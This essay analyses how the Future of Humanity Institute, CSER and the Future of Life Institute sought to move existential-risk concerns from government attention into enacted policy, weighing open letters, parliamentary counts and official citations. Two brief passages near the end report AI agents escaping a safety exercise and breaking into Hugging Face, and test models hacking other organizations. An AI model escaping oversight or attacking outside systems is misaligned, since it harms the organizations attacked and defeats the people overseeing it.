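# Agenda-setting and policy change in the government work of existential-risk research centers

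## The centers and the steps between an idea and a policy

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It is the most severe kind of global catastrophic risk, which covers any risk of very large harm across the world. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish existential catastrophes from lesser ones by whether humanity could recover. Thresholds for global catastrophic risk vary. Cremades (2026), describing a survey of emerging threats by 30 researchers, roughly defined it as the risk of an event that could kill a quarter of humanity, or severely disrupt the food, energy or governance systems that everyone depends on.

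Since 2005, a small group of research centers has tried to make governments take existential risks seriously. The best known are the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which belongs to no university. People from these centers have spoken in parliaments and at the United Nations, so officials have listened to them. It is much harder to establish whether any government then did something it would not otherwise have done.

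### Three centers, two ways of working

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. It was never a separate legal entity but part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and accounts. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest history, an insider's account that Sandberg calls neither unbiased nor complete. Bostrom had three salaried researchers in the early years, and the staff had grown to about 40 just before the pandemic. Before 2016, the Oxford Martin School, the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors gave a little over £4 million in total. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, then granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI left a large part of the second grant unspent because the faculty was slow to process hires and froze hiring and fundraising from 2020.

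FHI's work with governments consisted mostly of individual researchers sharing their expertise. By Sandberg's count, the UK Parliament invited eight FHI researchers to present. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, advised the UN Secretary-General's office, and several junior researchers took temporary government posts to advise on technology policy.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was founded in 2012 by Martin Rees, then Astronomer Royal; the philosopher Huw Price; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, and its *About us* page lists a full-time team of fourteen. Like FHI, it is part of a university, and since 2023 it has belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Philanthropy pays for much of its work. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes a multi-million-dollar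 endowment from Carl Feinberg for a professorship of global risk within CSER, which should last longer than any ordinary grant.

In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, CSER staff (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024) describe how they approach governments, drawing on six of the center's own cases. These include evidence on AI to the House of Lords, advice to the Cabinet Office and a system for spotting future threats that CSER designed with the World Health Organization. Much of the work is routine. Researchers watch official websites for calls for evidence and go through intermediaries who already know the officials. When they spoke to the Cabinet Office, they followed a script so that they wouldn't miss any key points. For the negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention, they drafted several versions of one workshop report to suit different readers.

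They advise researchers to fit the message to the aims policymakers already have, unless the purpose is to change those aims, which is "a very tall order". This advice is in tension with the larger mission, because putting human extinction on a government's agenda more or less means changing those aims. A center that follows the advice faithfully may win small, sensible adjustments without changing the agenda.

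FLI, founded in 2014, is an independent non-profit organization. The cosmologist Max Tegmark is its president and the physicist Anthony Aguirre its executive director. Elon Musk funded its first grants for AI safety research, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a large unconditional gift, part of which serves as an endowment. The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* shows that this gift let FLI spend $17.4 million in a year when its income was about $85,000. Grantmaking took $8.4 million of that. Another $5.3 million went to policy research, outreach and advocacy, roughly what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together gave FHI in its first decade.

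FLI campaigns openly. In 2024 its main American effort was supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed. It also campaigned to ban deepfakes. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, its head of US policy declared in *Statement* (Kleinman 2026) that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that Americans had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. A university department would be unlikely to publish such a statement.

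Some university research centers also do advocacy. In its submission to the UK's national research assessment, reproduced by Rios Rojas and colleagues, CSER credits its "research and lobbying activity", and its researchers helped to draft a parliamentary bill. Sandberg writes that FHI favored "a form of advocacy" once it had an important insight to pass on. In practice, FLI's policy work is easier to trace because it states its demands in public, so anyone can compare them with what a legislature passed. University researchers often advise officials in private, or in workshops that forbid attributing remarks, and a footnote may be the only trace of their advice.

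The centers also share money and people, so one center's account of another is weak evidence. FLI's first round of grants, in 2015, gave FHI researchers $1.8 million. FLI later gave Cambridge $1 million, and according to its grant page, *University of Cambridge*, CSER could not have recruited its previous director without FLI's support. Tallinn, a founder of CSER, is on FLI's board. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from administering FHI to become CSER's first executive director.

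Four nearby bodies come up again and again in the record:

- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that links researchers with UK officials. It published *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on the country's resilience to extreme risks that FHI and CSER researchers helped to write.
- The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations brought together British parliamentarians of several parties from January 2018. It grew out of a project by Cambridge students whom CSER advised. Such groups have no formal powers, and a secretariat of outside staff does most of the work.
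- The Global Priorities Project was a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. With Finland's foreign ministry it organized a workshop that led to a 2017 report on existential risk and diplomacy.
- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began in 2017 as an FHI program under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. It became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

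### Where they stand in late 2026

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. According to its surviving website, AI companies, government agencies and other research centers now pursue the institute's topics, and its former staff continue the work at Oxford and elsewhere.

CSER has become more of a teaching department. Its director is also a professor of international and global history, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* page. The University of Cambridge's job advertisement *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* was for a lecturer to start by September 2026 and teach on CSER's master's course. The theme of the center's 2026 conference was governance, with sessions on climate, AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, according to a call for posters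 in C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*.

FLI has grown to more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe, and it now spends much of its effort building a political movement. In March 2026 it publicized a declaration by conservative, progressive and civil-society groups. Hardin (2026) presented the declaration's principles as the movement's goals in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. FLI still grades AI companies on their safety practices in a regular index. In September it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross, among others. Ministers and UN officials there called on states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in November.

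That same month, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This was significant for an organization that had spent twelve years warning about extreme risks. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls but immediately added that the situation required practical solutions. The rest of this analysis examines how far such calls are from those solutions.

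### From access to reduced risk

The table lists seven steps between an idea and a policy. Each step has a test that readers can apply to a claim without knowing the motives of the people who make it.

| Step | Test | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Access to officials | An official or legislator hears the center's people, in a meeting, a hearing or a temporary post | Witness lists, diaries, staff records |
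| Mention | An official text or speech names the center, cites its work or uses its concepts | The text itself |
| Formal recommendation | An official body, such as a parliamentary committee, advises the government in writing to do a particular thing | Committee and review reports |
| Government commitment | The government states that it will act | Official replies, strategies, ministers' statements |
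| Enacted measure | A new law, budget line, institution or official rule exists | Statutes, budgets, published procedures |
| Implementation | People are doing what the measure requires, with the money to do it | Accounts, audits, staffing figures |
| Reduced risk | The catastrophe has become less likely, or would do less harm | Exercises, models, expert estimates |

A proposal that a center publishes under its own name does not count as a formal recommendation, since anyone can publish one. Agenda-setting means getting an issue onto the list of matters that officials seriously consider, and it tends to show up as access and mentions. Policy change requires a measure that somebody carries out. The steps don't always follow the order a table suggests. A researcher on loan to a ministry might change a procedure without any public record of it, and a government can commit to something that no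 committee recommended.

Sorting real cases this way often shows less progress than one might expect. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's notable examples of early progress at the policy level were a chapter in the 2014 annual report of the UK's chief scientific adviser and the report that Finland sponsored, both of which are mentions. CSER researchers also helped to draft a bill on the welfare of future generations, which passed the House of Lords but ran out of time in the Commons and was never enacted.

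A hypothetical case shows how a center can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Suppose a center calculates that a very large volcanic eruption could dim the sun and ruin two harvests in a row, and proposes that the state keep six months of food in reserve. The agriculture minister meets the researchers for an hour and is impressed, but moves to another job in the spring, and the successor has never heard of them. At this point the center has gained only access. The next edition of the national risk assessment cites the center's estimate in its paragraph on volcanoes, which counts as a mention, but does not refer to food.

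Two years later a parliamentary committee takes up the idea and recommends the reserve. The government could reply that it will keep the matter under review, and most proposals would probably end there. Suppose it instead promises a reserve within three years. Parliament then passes a Food Reserve Act that requires the ministry to hold six months of supplies but provides hardly any money, so the ministry buys only enough for nineteen days.

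The center could now truthfully list on its website a meeting with a minister, a citation in the risk assessment, a committee's endorsement, a government promise and an Act of Parliament, but the country would have nineteen days of food. Even a full reserve would run out long before a third harvest, and it would do nothing for people in other countries, so the global risk would barely change. The Act might still be worth having, because after a smaller eruption and a bad year for prices, a finance minister could fund an existing duty much faster than anyone could create a new one. A fair assessment has to allow for such delayed effects.

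Reduced risk is the hardest step to test. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out that very rare or unprecedented events provide little data and little chance to learn from experience. A year without a catastrophe is also likely whether or not a measure worked. Most of the checkable evidence concerns implementation or earlier steps.

### Who needs the answer

Donors need to know how ideas become policy to decide what to fund. Feinberg told the University of Cambridge that he gave in the "hope (and expectation)" that the discipline would have an impact. If attention usually leads to policy after a few years, reports and conferences are a good use of donors' money. If proposals tend to stall after a minister makes a promise, donors would do better to fund people who keep pressing the department. FLI is unusual because it lives off an endowment, so no outside funder asks each year what the money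 achieved.

For the centers, this is partly a question of staff time, because policy work takes researchers away from the publications that academic careers depend on. Rios Rojas and colleagues warn that success may be minimal and is difficult to track or credit. British universities also have a financial reason to present their policy influence well, since the national assessment that informs their funding includes impact case studies, which are short accounts of what research changed outside academia.

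The public has two competing interests. A few wealthy donors finance organizations that try to change the law, and citizens may reasonably want to know whether those organizations have too much influence. Citizens may also be relying on protection that doesn't exist. Someone who hears a prime minister talk about human extinction at the UN could easily assume that some department is handling the problem, with a budget and a plan.

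## What agenda-setting is, and whether the centers did it

Research on agenda-setting began with newspapers. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued that the news media strongly influence which subjects people think about, but have less influence on what they conclude. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) applies that idea to Swedish opinion pages. The standard accounts of agenda-setting in government are John Kingdon's 1984 book and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's 1993 book. The two books lead to rather different expectations of what a research center can do.

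### What the two theories predict

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects that officials are seriously attending to at a given time, from the decision agenda, a shorter list of subjects on which they are about to decide something. Congress heard from 102 witnesses on AI in 2025. Yet in August 2026, members of the House wrote to the Speaker to complain that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, AI was on the governmental agenda, but the dangers that worried these members had not reached the decision agenda.

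Kingdon thought that three largely separate streams feed these lists:

- **Problems.** Officials notice a condition because a statistic worsens, a program fails or a disaster happens, and they come to see it as something the government ought to fix.
- **Policies.** Academics, civil servants and think-tank staff circulate proposals for years. The survivors tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians.
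- **Politics.** Elections, new ministers, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians want to do.

Attention leads to a decision when somebody joins the three streams during a brief opportunity, which Kingdon called a policy window. The problem has to be pressing, a proposal has to be ready, and the people in office need a reason to act. The window may close when the minister leaves the post, or when the government takes a small step and believes it has dealt with the problem.

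Kingdon found that elected politicians and their appointees did most to set the agenda, while academics mainly influenced which options were considered. If this is right, a center has little control over when ministers start to worry about extinction, but considerably more over which proposals they find once they do. Its reports might have no visible effect for a decade and then provide the only worked-out plan available in a crisis.

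Baumgartner and Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, followed issues over much longer periods and found long stretches of near-stability broken by sudden large changes. In quiet periods, a small group of insiders controls a policy and sustains a favorable public image of it. Change comes when opponents attach a different image to the issue and take it to another venue, such as a court or a new committee. Attention to the issue then draws more attention. For example, American nuclear power was first seen as a source of cheap energy and progress, but critics recast it as a danger and challenged it through regulators, courts and state governments. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although many people later remembered the accident as the cause.

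That example matters for the centers because people can credit a dramatic event with a change that years of argument had prepared. Baumgartner and Jones would also expect a center's influence to be very uneven over time. An evaluator would find almost none in a quiet decade, but might credit the center with far too much just after a sudden policy change. In their account, a center's main tools are the image of the issue and the choice of venue, while in Kingdon's they are its proposals. Kingdon's account would be supported if a center's specific measures appeared in official plans after a crisis, and Baumgartner and Jones's if officials began to describe a technology as a threat to humanity after previously describing it as an industry.

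### What the counts measure

Few people dispute that attention to existential risk has risen, at least for AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes one of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI, but still describes the level of international concern as "unprecedented". A critic has no motive to exaggerate the centers' success, so this is better evidence than the centers' own annual reports. Nobody seems to have published a running count of mentions of "existential risk" in Hansard, the record of UK parliamentary debates, or in the US Congressional Record.

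The only count for the UN comes from *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020), which found 97 mentions of existential risks in a search of the UN Digital Library. Nuclear war accounted for 67 of them. The other 30 covered AI, synthetic biology, supervolcanoes, every other risk, and existential risk as a category. Nuclear war had been on the UN's agenda since the 1940s, so the centers did not put it there. A single total can't show a trend, but one this low, fifteen years after FHI's founding, suggests that the centers had so far made little visible difference to the UN's documents.

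A repeat of the search would probably find more, given how world leaders spoke about superintelligence at the UN in September 2026. Anyone repeating it would also have to account for documents that the centers helped write. For example, two CSER researchers helped staff of the UN's disaster-risk office write *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing on existential catastrophes. A simple word count would include the researchers' own sentences as UN interest in their subject.

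Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and still 102 in 2025. This looks very much like one of Baumgartner and Jones's jumps. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the one that began in 2025, the share of witnesses from academia, which includes university centers like CSER, fell from 26% to 15%. Industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, and the share of the category that includes campaigning non-profits like FLI rose from 26% to 38%. Because the total had grown, there were still about fifteen academics in 2025, three times as many as all the witnesses in 2017.

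These figures are for AI in general. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses under twelve subjects, none of which is catastrophic risk. General AI governance had the most witnesses, with 113 over nine years, followed by national security and defense with 74. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* also counts mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries, whether the debate is about data center subsidies or extinction. Those mentions rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the 2016 level.

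The count closest to the centers' own work comes from the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. Its secretariat tracked use of the phrase "future generations" in Parliament, relative to the word "and" to adjust for how much members spoke each year. In June 2020 the group reported that use of the phrase had risen about 2.5 times since the group's creation in 2017. It warned that some of the rise came from debates on the Future Generations Bill, which its own staff had helped to draft, and that it had not managed to separate these from more general use. A year later Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, put the figure at 3.6 times the 2013 level. Their target had been 4 times, which they now thought too ambitious. They attributed the increase partly to their briefings and partly to causes unrelated to them.

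The debates on the bill were real and should still count for something, but a group can raise this kind of count by its own efforts. Brian and Hilton list the phrase among "baseline changes", meaning shifts in the background, which they distinguish from "traction", the results of planned work. Yet they also report that the secretariat drafted words for the MP Wera Hobhouse to use in a debate in May 2021, and in the speech as they reproduce it, she calls for a "Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill". At least some of the change they class as baseline therefore resulted from planned work.

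The 2020 report also contains evidence that points the other way. It put the rise between March 2019 and May 2020 at 40%. If use of the phrase had grown to 2.5 times its 2017 level by May 2020, it must already have been at nearly 1.8 times that level by March 2019. Until then, students and volunteers had run the group, holding an event about every three months that few parliamentarians attended, so they are unlikely to have caused most of that earlier increase. The phrase also had other sources, since climate campaigners often use it and Wales had passed a law on the well-being of future generations in 2015.

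### Three open letters

FLI's open letters are a better test than word counts, because each had a date and a public demand.

In January 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind signed it. Much of the press coverage focused on Hawking and Musk. Within days Musk pledged $10 million for such research. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews media studies that found that reporting on AI began to climb steeply between 2014 and 2016. The letter came out in the middle of that period, but machine learning was also advancing rapidly then, and most of the coverage was favorable to AI.

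The signatories asked for money and researchers for a neglected subject, which a private donor could supply, and they got both. They did not ask for a law. A second FLI letter, that July, demanded that governments ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In September 2026 ministers were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin.

The best-known letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Musk and Russell signed again, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. According to *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the signatories' motives, FLI approached leading researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication and collected hundreds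 of signatures, which gave the letter its credibility. The study describes the public reaction as "explosive".

Much of the reaction was hostile. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that the real dangers were present ones. Bruinsma and colleagues count job losses, disinformation and biased systems among these. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites other critics, who observed that some prominent signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. It also reports that 59% of 2,407 Americans in an online survey supported "the Pause letters". The paper uses this name for both FLI's letter and a later statement on extinction that didn't ask for a pause, so the survey is poor evidence of support for stopping work.

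No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, convened an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. If the letter helped bring about the summit, it brought AI safety to the attention of heads of government without securing the six-month pause it had called for. That failure fits Kingdon's account of agenda-setting. The demand was simple, but the letter offered governments no detailed way to enforce a pause, and in March 2023 few politicians had a reason to try.

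Bruinsma and colleagues give some idea of how far the argument spread outside the English-speaking world. They searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Eleven dealt mainly with long-term or existential risk. Academics wrote eight of these, people in industry wrote one, and the two groups co-wrote two. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces, none of them about long-term risk. Articles on long-term risk became somewhat more frequent in 2023, but articles on immediate risks increased much more. The sample is small, and a single mathematician wrote four of the pieces on long-term risk. The letter had an advantage in Sweden because Max Tegmark, FLI's president, is Swedish and appears in the national media as an expert, yet while it got academics to write about extinction, it apparently did not get politicians to do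 so.

FLI made a broader demand in an October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The signatories were a deliberate mixture. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. FLI counted over 15,000 signatures on the day of release, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000, including those of five Nobel laureates. A 2024 FLI letter that asked world leaders to act on climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI had attracted nearly 4,000. The organizers may have publicized the letters quite differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a readier public response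 to AI alone would fit the rest of the record.

Legislators took up the idea of a ban. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His demands match those in FLI's 2023 and 2025 letters, except that FLI's prohibition was conditional.

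It is unclear whether FLI influenced Sobel or Sanders. ControlAI, a newer campaigning non-profit, drafted Sobel's bill. Its staff also helped peers prepare for House of Lords debates on AI in January 2026, as the speakers acknowledged in the transcripts (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026; Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). According to Axios, Sanders instead cited admissions by AI companies' leaders and an attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise and broke into the company Hugging Face.

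Members of Congress were also using this language before FLI's October 2025 statement. In June 2025 Beall (2025) testified to a House committee about a race toward superintelligence and its existential risk. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda replying that this was "one of the largest existential threats" the country faced. The statement cannot have caused these remarks, although ten years of earlier campaigning may have contributed.

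### Rival explanations

The obvious alternative to the 2023 letter as an explanation for increased attention to AI's dangers is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the release. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842, and the share with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two annotators read 200 sentences about danger from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

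Particular abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, contributed most to this growth. Coverage of broad or unspecified threats, which are closer to the centers' concerns, also roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change, and their data could not prove it. The later period runs to the end of May 2023, so it combines sixteen weeks before FLI's letter with ten weeks after it. Still, ChatGPT is a more likely cause of the increase in coverage than the letter. Stanford HAI also links the jump in congressional witnesses to the spread of generative AI tools from late 2022.

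COVID-19 is a plausible cause of the earlier growth in interest, especially in Britain, where ministers' planning for the disaster had visibly failed. The parliamentary group's staff responded with a paper on what the government should learn from the pandemic about managing other risks, and senior civil servants came to its launch. This is how Kingdon expects specialists to have an effect, by offering proposals when a crisis opens a policy window. The pandemic explains much less of the rise in "future generations", since a good part of that rise came before it.

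Warnings from eminent scientists are the hardest cause to separate from the centers' work. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, seems to have begun speaking out independently. He did not sign the letter of March 2023, and he left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Beall's testimony two years later relied on the warnings of Nobel laureates. However, the Center for AI Safety, a body much like FLI, organized the best-known joint warning by scientists and company heads, the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction. Hinton signed it, as well as FLI's statement in 2025. Organizations of this kind wrote the texts, gathered the names and brought in the press, while the scientists lent their authority. The statements would have carried less weight without Hinton, who would probably have given interviews even if no one had organized them.

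By 2026 events were driving attention more directly. In a letter asking for hearings with AI executives, House members began their case with recent announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their test models had hacked other organizations (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) connects proposals from both parties with the same kind of incident. Staff at AI companies had also begun to say publicly that their products might cause human extinction, and Common Dreams reports that Sanders promised his bill in response to one such remark.

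The evidence so far suggests that the centers probably did not cause most of the increase in attention to AI. There is a stronger case that they influenced what politicians feared once they were paying attention. Everyday problems with chatbots, such as pupils using them to cheat, do not by themselves suggest human extinction, so somebody had to connect AI with that risk for a general audience. FHI's researchers had been making the connection in print for years, and FLI put it on front pages. This would be a change of image in Baumgartner and Jones's sense. But the centers' influence is an inference from timing and vocabulary, and better evidence could overturn it.

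Some of that evidence would be easy to get. Anyone with access to the articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected could divide them at 22 March 2023, as well as at the release of ChatGPT, to see whether talk of extinction jumped after the letter or was already rising. The counts would have to be daily, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter's date. Comparing countries would also help. Swedes had ChatGPT at the same time as the British, but Swedish politicians did not write about long-term risk, while a British prime minister convened a summit. Britain had FHI and CSER, but it also had DeepMind's headquarters and a prime minister with a strong interest in technology, so one pair of countries cannot settle whether the centers made the difference.

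Interviews and internal papers would be better evidence than word counts. Kingdon asked officials what they were working on and where the ideas had come from, and a historian could ask the same of the people who planned the 2023 summit. The case that the centers set the agenda would be much stronger if the planners' early drafts borrowed from an FHI paper or an FLI briefing, and weaker if a demonstration of GPT-4 or a conversation with Hinton prompted those drafts.

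Perhaps the most useful test concerns risks that have not been in the news. CSER researchers study very large volcanic eruptions, a subject that COVID-19 and ChatGPT did not promote. Boyd and Wilson's search of UN documents provides a baseline. If someone repeated the search, left out documents that the centers' staff had helped to write, and found many more mentions of supervolcanoes, the increase would be difficult to explain without the centers. If the new mentions were nearly all about AI and pandemics, events would be the more likely cause.

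## What a mention in an official document shows

Boyd and Wilson gave every mention equal weight when they searched the UN's documents, as any word count does. A minister's order that a department prepare for a volcanic winter counts the same as a clerk's footnote listing a paper about volcanoes. To tell the two apart, someone has to read the passage and work out what the official was using the center's work for.

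| Kind of mention | What officials had to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A text by the center's own staff in an official publication | Invite it and print it | Whether any official agreed |
| A footnote | Know of the work, or copy the reference from a witness | Whether the argument needed it |
| A quotation in a speech | Like the line | Whether the speaker wanted what the author wanted |
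| A borrowed concept | Make the idea part of official language | Where they found it |
| A passage that gives an official a duty | Commit somebody's time | Who prompted it, and whether anyone did the work |

A passage that gives an official a duty is the best sign that a government takes the subject seriously. It is often poor evidence of a particular center's influence, because officials who adopt an idea as their own have little reason to record where it came from. A chapter by a center's staff has a clear source, but officials can publish it without accepting any of its claims.

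### A chapter in the chief scientist's report

Sir Mark Walport, then the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser, devoted his first annual report to innovation and risk. It came out in November 2014 in two volumes, a short one with conclusions for policymakers and a much longer one of evidence from outside experts.

Two FHI researchers, Beckstead and Ord (2014), wrote chapter 10 of the evidence volume, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*. They argued that humans would probably not have lasted 200,000 years if the risk of natural extinction had been above 1 in 500 per century. New technologies have no such record. The chapter also reports a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 of whom replied. The median respondent gave an 8% chance that AI able to do most human jobs would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity, but Beckstead and Ord told readers not to take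 this figure at face value. Their main request was a modest one, for the government to consider existential risks, including long-term risks from AI, in its horizon-scanning, the routine search for future threats.

CSER's Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed a page on geoengineering, so two centers shared six pages of an official publication. The Government Office for Science stated at the front of the volume that the contributors' views were not the policy of any government.

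The shorter volume is a better guide to what the chief scientist himself thought. On page 6 of *Innovation*, Walport and Craig (2014) mentioned Beckstead and Ord's chapter in a paragraph they began by telling readers to "be careful of the 'Pandora's box' argument", the claim that a new technology could have unforeseen consequences that endanger the human race. They called the chapter's subject a "very narrow class of risk" and agreed that governments must constantly scan the horizon for it. Then they remarked that the earliest humans had already opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire. None of their recommendations concerns existential risk.

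The Royal Society of Biology highlighted the Pandora's box caution in *Innovation and GM* (2014), a news item from the same week. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh later counted the chapter, part of which Ó hÉigeartaigh had written, as a notable example of early progress. It looks more like a polite hearing than progress. The centers put their argument to policymakers in their own words and won agreement on horizon-scanning, but the chief scientist raised their central worry while arguing against too much caution.

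### Two footnotes

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a paper on how criminals, propagandists and hostile states could exploit AI. It grew out of a workshop that CSER and FHI organized together, and staff from other organizations helped write it, so all of these organizations can count the same citations. In *Existential Risk*, the impact case study that the University of Cambridge submitted for CSER, the evidence of the paper's official use consists of two footnotes. One is footnote 9 in a report by the House of Lords committee on AI. The other is footnote 3 in an American analysis of technical standards for AI, from a program led by the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The university gives the footnote numbers but doesn't describe what either text took from the paper.

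The British footnote is the ninth in the House of Lords' *AI in the UK*. Lords committees normally number their footnotes straight through, so it should fall in the opening pages, well before the discussion of criminal misuse, the paper's subject, begins on page 98. The footnote probably supports a piece of background, and the committee is unlikely to have relied on it when considering crime. The American program brings together analysts from government and private companies, so a footnote in one of its papers is weak evidence of a department's policy.

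The Lords committee also rejected the centers' larger concern in the same report. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a critical blog post published the day after the report, quotes the committee's summary, which mentions superintelligent machines and then describes AI's real opportunities and risks as "far more mundane". This is consistent with citing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, because a reader can accept all of that paper's claims about fraud and hacking without believing that AI might end humanity. A citation of the paper is evidence that the centers do respectable work on computer security, but it is not much evidence about whether the committee accepted existential risk.

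The Lords debated the report that November. Martin Rees, a member of the House and a founder of CSER, called the report "timely and balanced" (Rees, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*). His speech is in the parliamentary record, so it would inflate a word count, as would the UN briefing that CSER researchers helped to write.

### Two speeches in 2021

On 13 July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, a Cabinet Office minister, launched a public call for evidence on how to make the country more resilient. *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021* (Mordaunt, 2021) describes international work on existential risk as "relatively new". Mordaunt said the government needed to follow and understand organizations like "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" to learn about humanity's prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters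 on an unprecedented scale. She plainly meant FHI, though she got its name slightly wrong.

Brian and Hilton, who were on the staff of the parliamentary group for future generations, wrote that Mordaunt had mentioned both CSER and FHI, and that she "cribs central themes" from *Future Proof*. CSER is not in the published text. She may have added it when she spoke, or Brian and Hilton may have misremembered, since they also date the launch to September. Their claim about *Future Proof* is harder to judge. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) had set out a plan for the UK's resilience to extreme risks just six weeks earlier, so the timing fits. But any minister responsible for resilience would have talked that summer about learning from the pandemic and preparing for the next disaster. Brian and Hilton rated their own group's part in this as unclear and probably small, and its part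 in the UN's *Our Common Agenda*, which also discusses existential risk, as negligible.

In her passage on FHI, Mordaunt assigned no tasks and named no department to do the work of following and understanding. The measures she announced, such as a national center for crisis data and emergency alerts to mobile phones, were for floods, attacks and other familiar emergencies. Just before mentioning FHI, she had called climate change a "truly existential risk", so she may not have used "existential" quite as Bostrom does.

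The centers still found the passage useful. Within days, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) called the speech encouraging. The following year, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a CSER paper written jointly with FHI and CLTR, quoted her words in support of further proposals. Once a minister has said in public that the government needs to understand a risk, campaigners can keep asking what it has done to understand it.

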